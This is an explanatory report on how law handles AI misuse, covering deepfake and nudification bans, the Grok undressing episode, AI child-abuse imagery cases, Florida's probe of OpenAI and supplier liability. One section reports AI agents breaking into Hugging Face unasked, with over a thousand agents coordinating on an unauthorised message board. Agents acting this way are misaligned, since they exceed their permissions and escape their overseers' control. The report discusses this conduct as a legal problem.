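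A defendant can avoid conviction by showing a reasonable excuse, such as journalism or academic research. In *R v G* (2009), a prisoner with schizophrenia had collected information about explosives and said he had done it to annoy the prison staff. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that this wasn't a reasonable excuse. It also limited the offence to information that would give a terrorist practical help, and excluded everyday material such as a street map.

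Section 58 restricts the reader, not the model. Someone in London who gets a working bomb recipe from a chatbot purely out of curiosity could therefore commit a serious crime by reading the answer, even if the law allowed the model to give it. In New York, the same person would not commit an offence under section 842(p) without sharing the recipe.

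## What happened when both approaches were tried on sexual images?

Governments have gone further with both approaches on fake sexual images than on any other kind of AI misuse. Since 2025, the United States and Britain have created new crimes for sharing or making such images of real people. Britain and the European Union have also banned some of the tools used to make them.

### Punishing people who make or share the images

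President Trump signed the main US law, the Take It Down Act, in May 2025. The Act makes it a federal crime to publish an intimate image of an identifiable person online without their consent. The image can be a real photograph or a "digital forgery", a fake that a reasonable person couldn't tell from a real one. If a forgery shows an adult, prosecutors also have to prove that publishing it caused harm or that the accused meant it to. The maximum sentence is two years, or three if the image shows a minor. Threatening to publish an image can also be a crime, but the Act doesn't cover someone who makes a fake of an adult and keeps it private.

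Websites and apps that host users' posts have a separate duty to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid report. crypto.news (2026) reports that they had until 19 May 2026 to set up a procedure or face action by the Federal Trade Commission. This duty limits how far an image spreads, regardless of who made it or which model they used. But platforms have little reason to check doubtful reports carefully, because the deadline is short and the Act protects them if they remove a lawful picture in good faith.

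The first person convicted under the Act was James Strahler of Columbus, Ohio, who pleaded guilty in April 2026. According to the US Department of Justice, he had more than 24 AI platforms and more than 100 web-based AI models on his phone, and he harassed his victims with calls, texts and online posts. Court Watch's *The Rabbit Hole* reports that he uploaded fakes of a woman and her mother to an anonymous adult website. He also made sexual images of boys from his community. 404 Media's *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* reports that he received a 15-year sentence after investigators found over 3,000 real and AI-generated abuse images.

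The new law can account for only a small part of Strahler's sentence, because its maximum for a forgery of an adult is two years. He also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene images of child sexual abuse, which were already serious federal crimes. The law probably matters more for people who publish a fake of an adult and do nothing else. The hundred models on his phone also make it harder to argue for restricting models, because if one had refused a request, he could have tried another.

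In Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026), experts warn that these cases are becoming harder to prosecute.

States can impose much longer sentences. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026) mentions a man who received 135 years for possessing child sexual abuse material. Only some of his images were AI-made, so the case shows little about how a court would sentence someone for AI images alone. Another Florida defendant faces 100 charges, 46 of them involving AI-generated material. In March 2026 Florida also raised the offence for such material to a second-degree felony, which carries up to 15 years. Nagin's review of deterrence suggests that these longer sentences will prevent less crime than catching more offenders would.

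Britain punishes people at an earlier stage. Since 6 February 2026, it has been a crime in England and Wales to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. Parliament had passed the offence the previous summer, but the government hadn't brought it into force. Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026) explains that the scandal over Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, prompted ministers to act.

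### The Grok episode

Grok is built into X, Musk's social network. In late 2025 and early 2026, users could reply to somebody's photograph and ask Grok to undress the person in it, and Grok would post the result publicly. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* lists women, celebrities, politicians and reportedly minors among the victims. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, describes images of children in sexualised positions and reports at least 23,000 child abuse images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated that number from a sample of Grok's images over 11 days, so it is better treated as a rough estimate than as a minimum.

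According to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), X first warned users at the start of January that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. Sexual images continued to appear after the warning. On about 9 January, X limited Grok's image-making on the network to paying subscribers, and the following week it said it had stopped Grok from editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothes such as bikinis.

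The New York Times reported that the number of images fell significantly after image generation with Grok on X was limited to subscribers. This suggests that changing the tool achieved more than warning its users. But the limit stopped most people from making any images with Grok on X, including harmless ones. X also had payment details for everyone who could still make images, which may have deterred some subscribers from misusing it. Several governments were also threatening X by then, and Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok within days of the limit, which could explain a little of the fall.

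There is less evidence about the later, more precise change. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation still found explicit AI-made content on Grok. Without counts made the same way before and after the change, nobody can tell whether the safeguards were stopping most requests or only a few.

Regulators moved much more slowly than the company. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation in January and could fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater. In October Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on the case. The European Commission is investigating under the Digital Services Act, which already required the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle therefore asks whether Europe needs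 more AI rules or should enforce the ones it has. A new ban won't help much if an investigation under it takes a year, though the prospect of a large fine may have been one reason X changed Grok within weeks.

### Banning the tools

By December 2026 several governments had laws against the tools as well as their users.

| Law | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Tennessee | Possessing, making or distributing software specifically designed to make AI child abuse material | In force since July 2025 |
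| California, AB 621 | Lawsuits against deepfake pornography services and companies that knowingly keep them running | In force since January 2026 |
| UK, nudification tools | Making or supplying a tool for fake intimate images | In force since 29 June 2026 |
| UK, child abuse image generators | Making, possessing or supplying a tool for such images | Passed in 2026, but not in force as of late August |
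| EU, amendment to the AI Act | Putting systems on the market that make either kind of image, and using them for that purpose | In force since 2 December 2026 |

All these laws have to distinguish a tool for abuse from a general image model that somebody abuses. The simplest test is what the maker designed the tool to do. Tennessee uses a test of this kind, and so does Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* in its offence on child abuse image generators, which has a maximum sentence of five years. The offence applies to anything "made or adapted for use" in creating the images, including a program, a file or an online service. That would cover a copy of a general model that somebody has trained further on abuse images, but not normally the model as its developer released it.

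Because the offence covers possession, it would apply to a model on a home computer, which no provider can filter, though the police would still have to find it. The same Act extends an existing ban on possessing "paedophile manuals" to cover advice on creating abuse images. Like Britain's law on terrorist manuals, this restricts information by punishing the reader. The extension also had no start date as of late August.

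Britain uses a looser test for nudification apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. Under another section of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, it is a crime to make or supply something that a reasonable person would consider to be for creating fake intimate images. The court must look at all the circumstances, which could presumably include the tool's name, advertising and default settings. A developer therefore can't escape liability simply by calling an undressing app a photo editor. The maximum sentence is three years, and if a company commits the crime, directors who agreed to it or deliberately ignored it can be guilty too.

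An accused supplier has a defence if it can prove that it took "all reasonable steps" to prevent people from using the tool without the consent of the person shown. This leaves room for adult services that check consent. Makers of general image models may still worry, because "all" is demanding and they would have to prove the defence. The Home Office did not publish its guidance for police, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), until October, more than three months after the offence began.

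The EU's ban came out of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law mainly meant to simplify the AI Act and delay some of its deadlines. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the ban wasn't in the Commission's original proposal. An account of the political agreement, The Next Web's *Brussels strikes deal to thin out AI Act and outlaw nudification apps*, described it as a ban on tools whose "primary purpose" is making these images. The final version goes further. As Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains, it applies to a provider in two cases:

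- The system's intended purpose is to make the material.
- Making it is a foreseeable and repeatable result of how the system works, without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent it and to correct misuse that people report.

The second case covers general models and would probably have covered Grok as it was in early January, since millions of people could see that the requests worked. The British offence applies less clearly to Grok, because a reasonable person might consider it a general chatbot with an image editor that had weak safeguards.

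Providers can choose their own safeguards. The EU law's introduction suggests filtering the training data, training the model to refuse, checking its output and detecting abusive accounts. The measures have to match the state of the art and demonstrably make the images less likely. For an open-weight model, what counts as a reasonable correction depends partly on how the developer released it. If someone trains a downloaded model on thousands of abuse images, the original developer is probably not responsible, because that is a significant modification. The developer could still be responsible if someone deletes a few lines of code to switch off a filter, because that may not count as a significant modification.

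The EU ban mostly doesn't reach ordinary users, because it covers "deployers", which under the AI Act excludes people using AI for personal, non-professional activity. If a man uses AI at home to undress a colleague in a photograph, his case is left to national criminal law. A 2024 EU directive gives most member states until June 2027 to criminalise publishing such fakes. Companies that break the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push*.

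### What lawful use do the bans block?

The bans block little lawful use. Nobody has a right to make sexual images of real children, and very few people who upload a stranger's photograph to an undressing app have that person's permission. In the earlier example of a misuse filter, only 10 of a million requests were malicious, so even an accurate filter mostly blocked innocent people. On an undressing app, by contrast, most requests are misuse. Even if half of the users had consent from the people pictured, closing the app would stop one misuse for each lawful use it blocked, and the lawful users could take a photograph instead.

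Most of the uses worth protecting are similar to those the EU bans but fall outside the ban. It doesn't cover nudes that depict no identifiable person, cartoonish bodies, pictures in which the intimate parts stay covered, or images made with the subject's explicit consent. It also allows medical simulations and apps that let shoppers try on clothes. Developers may still build models that can produce realistic bodies, as long as the product they release has adequate safeguards.

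A general model with a strict filter could still refuse a breast-cancer diagram or a classical painting. The EU law reduces that risk by defining the banned output narrowly, but a provider facing a fine of 7% of its turnover has a reason to block more than the law requires.

### Images of children who don't exist

American law distinguishes fake images of real children from images of children who don't exist. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down parts of a federal law against "virtual" child pornography. The Court had earlier allowed bans on real child pornography because making it requires the abuse of a child, but virtual images record no such crime. The government argued that virtual images might encourage abusers, help them groom victims, and make it harder to prosecute people with real images. The Court didn't think these reasons justified such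 a broad ban. It didn't rule on a separate provision covering altered pictures of identifiable children.

Congress responded in 2003 with a narrower law against *obscene* images of child abuse, including drawings and computer-generated pictures. The First Amendment doesn't protect obscenity, so prosecutors can use this law even when the images show no real child. In *United States v. Seaton* (2025), the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected a challenge from a man convicted of receiving obscene anime images. CounselStack's *United States v. Eddie Seaton* quotes the court as saying that it made no difference whether the children were fictional.

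But in *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court held that a state can't punish someone merely for possessing obscene material at home. It later refused to extend this protection to pornography made with real children. Together, *Stanley* and *Ashcroft* seem to protect the private possession of an obscene image of an imaginary child.

*United States v. Anderegg* tested this with AI. Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin man, used the open-weight model Stable Diffusion to make realistic images of children in sexual situations. According to The Independent, investigators found more than 13,000 AI-generated images on his devices, many of them child sexual abuse material. Techlicious reports that he came to their attention after he allegedly sent an image to a minor on Instagram and Meta, which owns Instagram, reported it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Prosecutors charged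 him with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images and with sending one to a minor.

A district judge dismissed the possession charge, and on 25 August 2026 the Seventh Circuit agreed. The appeals court found that *Stanley* and *Ashcroft* controlled the case and that the Supreme Court had already rejected all of the government's justifications, according to LAW.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026). Two of the three judges wrote separately to express concern about the result, according to The Daily Wire's *You Can't Be Charged For Possessing AI Child Porn, Court Rules*. Mealey's *7th Circuit* (2026) reports a call for more guidance from the Supreme Court because of advances in the technology.

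The ruling is narrower than many headlines implied. PACT's *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM is Constitutionally Protected* stresses that it concerns possession at home of images that don't depict a particular child. It doesn't protect someone who makes a sexual image of a neighbour's daughter, and the appeal didn't affect Anderegg's three other charges.

Still, AI makes the old gap more important. Somebody who wanted obscene pictures in 1969 usually had to get them from another person, and the law could punish the sale or delivery. A person with an image model at home doesn't need a supplier. If he never shares the images, no platform will report him, and prosecutors can't use the possession charge if the police find them by accident. Prosecutors could try a production charge, which courts may have to reconcile with *Stanley*.

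A ban on tools would apply earlier, but in the United States it might face the same objection. According to PACT, Anderegg modified Stable Diffusion. Britain's offence on child abuse image generators, once in force, would make it a crime to keep a copy adapted to produce such images. An American defendant charged under a law like Tennessee's could argue that if the Constitution protects having the images at home, it also protects having the means to make them. That argument would be much weaker if the tool made images of real children.

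### How can anyone test the safeguards?

The obvious way to test whether a model will produce child abuse images is to prompt it for some, but if it produces any, the tester has created illegal material. PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI-generated child abuse material* (2025) explains that developers in Britain could be criminally liable for this even when they were testing for safety. The images were also hard to stop in other ways, because child protection groups could usually act only after someone had put them online.

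The laws against image generators make testing more important and potentially riskier. The EU expects providers to have safeguards that demonstrably work. The British offences have defences for people investigating crime, the intelligence services, and Ofcom and those who assist it, but no general defence for a company's safety staff.

The British government set out plans for a "technology testing defence" in November 2025. Ministers can make regulations that protect authorised testers from prosecution. These testers could include AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), which finds child abuse images online and has them taken down. They would be able to check models before release, according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*. *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025)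 extended the plan to extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent.

The original bill let ministers authorise tests specifically for investigating child abuse image generators, according to a memorandum published by UK Parliament. The provision that replaced this power can supply defences to a wider set of offences. In the House of Lords, a speaker quoted in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025) argued that it would let companies find weaknesses and design out harmful outputs. But the defence depends on regulations and authorisation. A small developer or independent researcher without authorisation takes the same legal risk as before, much like the freelance security testers who can't get trusted access.

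Developers can do some testing without making illegal images by checking separately whether a model produces adult pornography and whether it can draw children. A model that can do both may be able to combine them. A model that was never trained on sexual images is less likely to produce abuse material. These tests can't show how well a filter blocks a determined user, which is what a regulator most needs to know.

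### Are there fewer images now?

There isn't yet enough data to tell whether the new British laws on AI tools have worked. The best-known British figures come from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), which recorded 426 reports of AI-generated child abuse material from January to October 2025, about twice as many as a year earlier. Images of children under three rose from 5 to 92. Both increases came before the laws, so they help explain why Parliament acted but can't be used to measure the laws' effect.

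The reports are also a poor measure of the total. DIGIT describes them as 426 pieces of material, but DSIT's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) explains that each report refers to a webpage, which may contain one image or many. The count includes only what the IWF finds and can recognise as AI-made, so it misses everything people keep on their own computers, where a ban on hosted tools is likely to push the more determined offenders.

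The EU ban is only days old, and the British offence on nudification tools has been in force for about five months. Researchers could usefully evaluate a law by sending the same kinds of request to the same apps before and after it takes effect, and by tracking how many victims report images to the police. Reports might rise at first just because victims learn that the law can help them.

In Britain, the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets ministers amend the Online Safety Act, which regulates social media and search engines, so that it could impose duties on AI services that generate illegal content. This part of the 2026 Act does not impose those duties itself, although UKTN's *New law cracks down on misogynistic abuse online* (2026) reported that the Act already requires chatbots to protect users from such content. Ministers must report their progress to Parliament by 31 December 2026 unless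 they have presented draft rules by then.

### Does this work for other kinds of misuse?

Sexual images are an unusually easy case for restriction because the harm is in the output itself. A provider can check a finished picture without guessing what the user plans to do next, which isn't true of phishing emails or hacking code. Consent creates a similar problem, since the same nude image could be made with or without the subject's agreement. But a provider loses very little by refusing to undress real people by default, while refusing all security work would leave defenders worse off.

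The EU's second test could still be a model for other narrow restrictions. It leaves developers free to build a general system and makes them responsible for preventing one defined result. This approach would suit instructions for making a nerve agent fairly well, because they are also recognisable and have few lawful uses. It wouldn't suit fraud, because almost any persuasive message can be part of a fraud.

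Restricting the easiest tool can also be worthwhile even when determined offenders have others. Strahler had a hundred models and Anderegg had one he could run himself, so a safer Grok would probably have stopped neither. Many of the people who used Grok were presumably less committed, and only had to type a sentence under a photograph. A similar restriction would do less to prevent a mass-casualty attack, where the main worry is a few people who are willing to look for another model.

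## Can the company behind a model be punished for a user's crime?

Prosecutors in Florida are trying to apply ordinary criminal law to the company that supplied the model, an option between punishing users and restricting models. This approach doesn't require a list of forbidden answers, and the company can be punished only after somebody has committed a crime.

### The Florida State University shooting

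On 17 April 2025 a gunman opened fire near the student union at Florida State University in Tallahassee. *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI* (Schneider, 2026) reports that he killed two men who worked on the campus and wounded six other people, though some reports say five. Prosecutors charged Phoenix Ikner, a student there, with murder and attempted murder and are seeking the death penalty. Investigators say he used his stepmother's former service weapon from her job as a sheriff's deputy.

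Ikner had been talking to ChatGPT. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, said Ikner asked it which gun to use, which ammunition went with it, and when he would find more people on campus. WLRN's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (2026) adds that in the last hours and minutes he asked how Florida punishes school shooters and how many victims it takes to get media attention. The court file in his case contains more than 200 AI messages. The public knows about them mostly from prosecutors, and no jury has considered them yet.

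The whole conversation gave much better evidence of a plan than any single message in it. A hunter might ask the question about ammunition, and any student might ask when the campus is busy. The questions about punishment and media attention are more alarming, but a criminology student could ask those too.

Florida Attorney General Uthmeier opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI in April 2026. In Florida, anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime can be as guilty as the person who commits it. "If ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder," Uthmeier said in his office's announcement. His office demanded OpenAI's policies on threats of violence and on reporting crimes to the police, as well as charts showing who ran the company. But Uthmeier admitted he wasn't sure OpenAI was criminally liable, according to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation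 into ChatGPT over FSU shooting*.

OpenAI replied that ChatGPT "is not responsible for this terrible crime". The company said the model had given factual answers that people could find in many public sources, and hadn't encouraged anything illegal. It also said it had contacted the police after the shooting to share information about the account.

Saying that the information was publicly available is a weaker legal defence than it sounds. Someone who knowingly gives a murderer the victim's address can't avoid liability by pointing out that it was in the phone book. But public availability does make it harder to argue that ChatGPT's help was substantial.

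Florida later widened the investigation to include the killing of two doctoral students at the University of South Florida. The suspect had allegedly asked ChatGPT about disposing of a body and whether neighbours could hear a gunshot. In June the state also filed a civil lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. In its 83-page complaint, the state argues that OpenAI should have known what damage its chatbot would do (Waagmeester, *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit*, 2026). A federal judge sent the lawsuit back to state court in September (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 2026).

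By early December 2026 Florida had announced no criminal charges against OpenAI. Ikner's trial won't start until 8 June 2027, according to WTXL's *Campus community waiting for closure after another FSU shooting trial delay*.

### Could a company be guilty of aiding and abetting?

Uthmeier's comparison with a person leaves out intent, the hardest thing to prove. A gun shop assistant who answers a customer's questions about ammunition isn't guilty of murder just because the customer later kills someone. Florida's standard jury instructions require a "conscious intent that the criminal act be done", and some word or act that the accused meant to help and that did help. Federal law is similar. In *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court required an act that furthers the crime and an intent to help bring it about, which includes knowing about the crime in advance.

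A company has no mind, so American courts usually look for a guilty employee. A company can be convicted if someone commits a crime while doing their job and at least partly for the company's benefit. The Supreme Court accepted this in 1909, in a case about a railway that paid illegal rebates. ChatGPT isn't an employee, and nothing published suggests that anyone at OpenAI read Ikner's messages before the shooting. Without such a person, prosecutors would struggle to prove that OpenAI knew about this crime, and it would be even harder to prove that OpenAI wanted it to succeed.

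OpenAI knows that some of its hundreds of millions of users will plan crimes, but that doesn't mean it knows of any particular crime. Every phone company and car manufacturer knows the same about its customers.

Some suppliers do meet the test. In *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the conspiracy conviction of a mail-order drug company that kept selling a small-town doctor far more morphine than a legitimate practice could use. Federal officials had warned the company that illegal sellers were using it as a source. A few years earlier, the Court had refused to uphold the convictions of people who merely sold sugar and yeast that ended up in illegal distilleries. The AI equivalent of the drug company would be someone who sells a chatbot advertised for phishing, or keeps serving a customer after learning that the customer runs a scam.

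OpenAI came closer to having this kind of knowledge in a Canadian case. In February 2026 an attacker in British Columbia killed eight people. OpenAI had banned the suspect's account months earlier, but the suspect opened another. According to a Wall Street Journal report that Michigan Public summarises, the first account had alarmed staff enough that they considered telling the police, but the company decided against it. OpenAI has since said it is strengthening its procedure for referring accounts to the police. Its staff knew about one worrying person, which is far more than anyone has shown in the Florida case. But OpenAI responded by closing that person's account, which is the opposite of trying to help them.

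Prosecutors could choose a crime that doesn't require intent to help. Uthmeier has said he will look at who "should have done what", which sounds more like manslaughter through extreme carelessness. In 2024 two Michigan juries convicted the parents of a school shooter of involuntary manslaughter, although neither parent wanted the shooting. But those parents knew the boy, had got him a gun, and had seen signs that he was in trouble, while OpenAI had a stranger's messages among those of hundreds of millions of people. The case would probably depend on what OpenAI's systems had flagged and whether a warning could have reached the police in time.

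### *Twitter v. Taamneh*

Victims can also sue, which is easier because they don't have to prove their case beyond reasonable doubt. But *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) shows how hard it is to hold a general-purpose service responsible for its users.

In 2017 a gunman working for Islamic State (ISIS) killed 39 people at a nightclub in Istanbul. Relatives of one victim, Nawras Alassaf, sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a law that lets victims of terrorism claim damages from anyone who "aids and abets, by knowingly providing substantial assistance". They argued that ISIS had used the platforms for years to recruit and raise money, that the companies knew this, and that their recommendation systems had shown ISIS content to people likely to be interested.

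The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. It accepted, for the purposes of the case, that the companies knew ISIS was using their services. But the companies had treated ISIS like any other user, and the relatives hadn't closely linked the platforms to the nightclub attack. Liability required conscious and culpable participation in the wrongdoing, and failing to remove bad users wasn't enough. The Court also said that a defendant who gives very direct help can be liable on somewhat weaker evidence of knowledge, and that stronger evidence of knowledge can partly make up for less direct help.

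In 2025 the Court used the same reasoning to throw out Mexico's lawsuit against American gun makers. Mexico said the makers knew that some dealers were supplying drug cartels. The Court held that Mexico hadn't plausibly shown that the makers took part in those sales, rather than being indifferent to them.

These cases favour AI companies, but a chatbot does differ from Twitter in 2017. Twitter carried messages that ISIS had written, while ChatGPT composes an answer to one person's question and can adapt it to a plan that the person has just described. That is more direct help, so a court might demand less knowledge. It would probably still demand some. (*Taamneh* interprets a federal terrorism law and doesn't bind a Florida court applying Florida's criminal law, though the Court drew on general principles that state courts often share.)

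### Florida's proposed crime

On 8 September 2026, Uthmeier proposed a law on AI-assisted crimes. It would let prosecutors seek criminal penalties against a business that owned, controlled or distributed an AI system that took part in a crime, according to The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026). CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies* lists the possible penalties, which include heavy fines, payments to victims, a court-appointed monitor and a ban on operating in the state.

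Uthmeier's office didn't publish a draft or explain what a company would have to know or intend. If the law required intent to help the criminal, it would add little to the existing rule on aiding and abetting, and OpenAI probably wouldn't be liable under either. If it required no guilty state of mind, a company could be guilty whenever its chatbot helped someone commit a crime, however careful the company had been. The word "distributed" could also extend the law to hosting sites such as Hugging Face.

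Florida's legislature doesn't hold its next regular session until March 2027, and no bill had emerged by early December.

Uthmeier also made a narrower complaint, that Ikner's questions should at least have led OpenAI to alert the police. A duty to report specific, credible threats would be much easier to comply with than a duty never to help a criminal. California's highest court created a similar duty for psychotherapists in *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976), after a patient told his therapist that he planned to kill a woman and then did so. But an AI company doesn't know its users the way a therapist knows a few dozen patients, so it would send some innocent people's conversations to the police.

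### When an AI agent breaks in unasked

Prosecuting users also fails when no user is guilty, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that more than 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them carried out the attack.

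The incident exposes a gap in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which was written for people and punishes someone who knowingly or intentionally gets into a computer without permission. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) explains that the Justice Department tells prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. An agent can't be a defendant, and OpenAI's staff could argue that they had tried to contain the agents.

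Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing on 30 September that the reports on the incident would read like a confession if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee". But that replacement matters, because an employee would have had the intent that the law requires. Leonard Bailey, who used to lead the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he wouldn't expect to use the present law for these break-ins. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, disagreed, arguing that only the first company this happened to could say it didn't know, and that after several incidents a repeat is at least "knowing". That may stretch the law too far, because a company that knows its agents might escape doesn't necessarily know that they will, or whose computers they will enter.

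Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, responded with the AI Agent Accountability Act, which they announced around 1 October. It would amend the hacking law to cover both the people who run agents and the companies that develop them. 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, a Chinese-language news report, describes two tests:

- An operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss.
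- A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent was capable of hacking, and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.

Both could face criminal charges as well as lawsuits, and Murphy said executives might go to prison. Congress hadn't passed the bill by December. Hawley's call for new AI rules put him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

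As 葉 describes it, the test for developers seems to go well beyond agents that act unasked, and could also apply when a criminal tells an agent to attack a company. The first half of the test will exclude almost nobody, because any developer of a good coding agent should know by now that it can hack. A case would then depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable. A jury would decide that after the damage, without a list of approved safeguards unless Congress or a court supplied one. "Should have known" is also an unusually low standard for a crime that can lead to prison, and is more common in lawsuits over accidents. And since users can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, a cautious company might decide not to release one.

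### Does liability leave models unregulated?

Supporters of liability often say it leaves design decisions to the company. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 bill, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue over the harm they cause. In *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, Senator Hawley's office says the bill would hold companies accountable "without stifling innovation". According to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026), the CLAIM Act, which Representative Lori Trahan proposed in October 2026, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers.

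Under these bills, companies would decide for themselves which questions to refuse, and they would consider their own costs. The filter in the earlier example wrongly blocked about 10,000 lawful requests to stop 9 misuses. Assuming each blocked request cost $5, the filter was worthwhile for society if each misuse would have done more than about $5,600 of harm. But most of that $5 is the user's loss. Suppose the company loses only 5 cents in revenue for each blocked request, or $500 in total. If it had to pay for all the harm its users did, it would switch on the filter whenever each misuse would do more than about $56 of harm. Even if courts made it pay for only one misuse in ten, it would switch on the filter at about $560 of harm per misuse, a tenth of the level at which the filter becomes worthwhile for society.

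The 5 cents is an invented figure, and competition would raise it, since people who meet too many refusals cancel their subscriptions. But the company still has a reason to refuse too often, because it bears little of the harm from an unhelpful answer, while a single helpful one could lead to a lawsuit over a massacre. If a statute bars instructions for nerve agents, the company at least knows that it may answer questions about hunting ammunition, which it can't know if it is liable for "contributing" to a crime.

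Criminal liability probably makes the bias worse. A company can insure against damages or treat them as a business cost, but no insurer can serve an executive's prison sentence. Volokh makes a related point about civil lawsuits in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* (2025). He says that people should be able to create works without fearing what a jury will make of harm done by a tiny fraction of the audience. (Whether that argument protects chatbots depends partly on whether their answers count as speech.)

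Florida's civil case shows how easily a lawsuit can become a restriction. On 28 September 2026, the state asked the court for a temporary order against OpenAI. According to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026), the order would stop the company from building new models without independent guardrails and keep minors off ChatGPT. Florida was asking a judge to impose these rules on one company under existing law, before it had won the case and without having passed a law on how models are built.

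### What happened after FOSTA

The best American evidence on how companies react to liability for what their users do comes from websites. A 1996 law, section 230, had mostly protected them from liability for what their users posted. In 2018 Congress passed a law known as FOSTA, which made an exception for sex trafficking. FOSTA made it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to run a website with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution. It also let states bring some prosecutions and made it easier for trafficking victims to sue.

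The classified ads site Craigslist closed its American personals section in March 2018, after Congress passed the bill but before the president signed it. Some people had used the section to sell sex, but many others had used it to look for a date or a friend. Craigslist said that any service can be misused and that it couldn't put the rest of its business at risk. Reddit banned several forums the same week.

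Prosecutors rarely charged anyone with the new crime. In 2021 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the Justice Department had brought one such case in almost three years. Officials told the auditors that the law was still new and that older charges, such as money laundering and racketeering, already worked. Between 2014 and 2020, the department had used those older charges in at least 11 cases against people who controlled such websites. The GAO also found that one person had sought damages under FOSTA and that a court had dismissed the case.

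So there was one prosecution, and a great many people lost a service they had used lawfully. Craigslist closed its personals even though the crime required intent, which it could plausibly have denied. A law based on what a company "should have known" would presumably frighten companies more. In 2023 a federal appeals court read FOSTA's crime narrowly, as covering roughly what aiding and abetting would, but the personals had closed five years earlier.

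Few prosecutions would be a sign of FOSTA's success if websites had stopped helping traffickers, but the audit gives some reason to doubt that they have. It reported that the market had broken up and that some sites had moved abroad, which made it harder for the police to gather tips and evidence. FOSTA was not the only cause, though. The FBI had seized Backpage, the biggest site for such advertisements, five days before the president signed the law, and that alone would have scattered its customers.

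Craigslist could also drop its personals unusually cheaply, because it kept its more profitable sections. Since OpenAI isn't going to close ChatGPT, it would probably limit what ChatGPT says about subjects that bring in little money and a lot of legal risk, such as guns, drugs and perhaps security research. People who depend on ChatGPT for those subjects would notice, even if most customers didn't.

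### Should companies pay for foreseeable harm?

The case for supplier liability is still stronger than FOSTA makes it look. An AI company knows its product better than any legislator does, because it has the test results and the records of past misuse. Its staff can also change the model next week, while a statute may take years. If the company doesn't have to pay for harm it could have prevented cheaply, victims bear the loss and the company has less reason to prevent the next case.

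This argument works best when the company could have prevented the harm without refusing many lawful users. Suppose a developer's own tests show that a simple trick makes its model give out weapon instructions, and it launches the model anyway to beat a competitor. Making the developer pay would be fair and would push others to fix such problems. The Florida questions, by contrast, were about ammunition and busy hours, which are ordinary subjects, and making the model refuse to discuss them would not have removed the danger. If OpenAI did anything wrong there, it was probably failing to notice the conversation as a whole.

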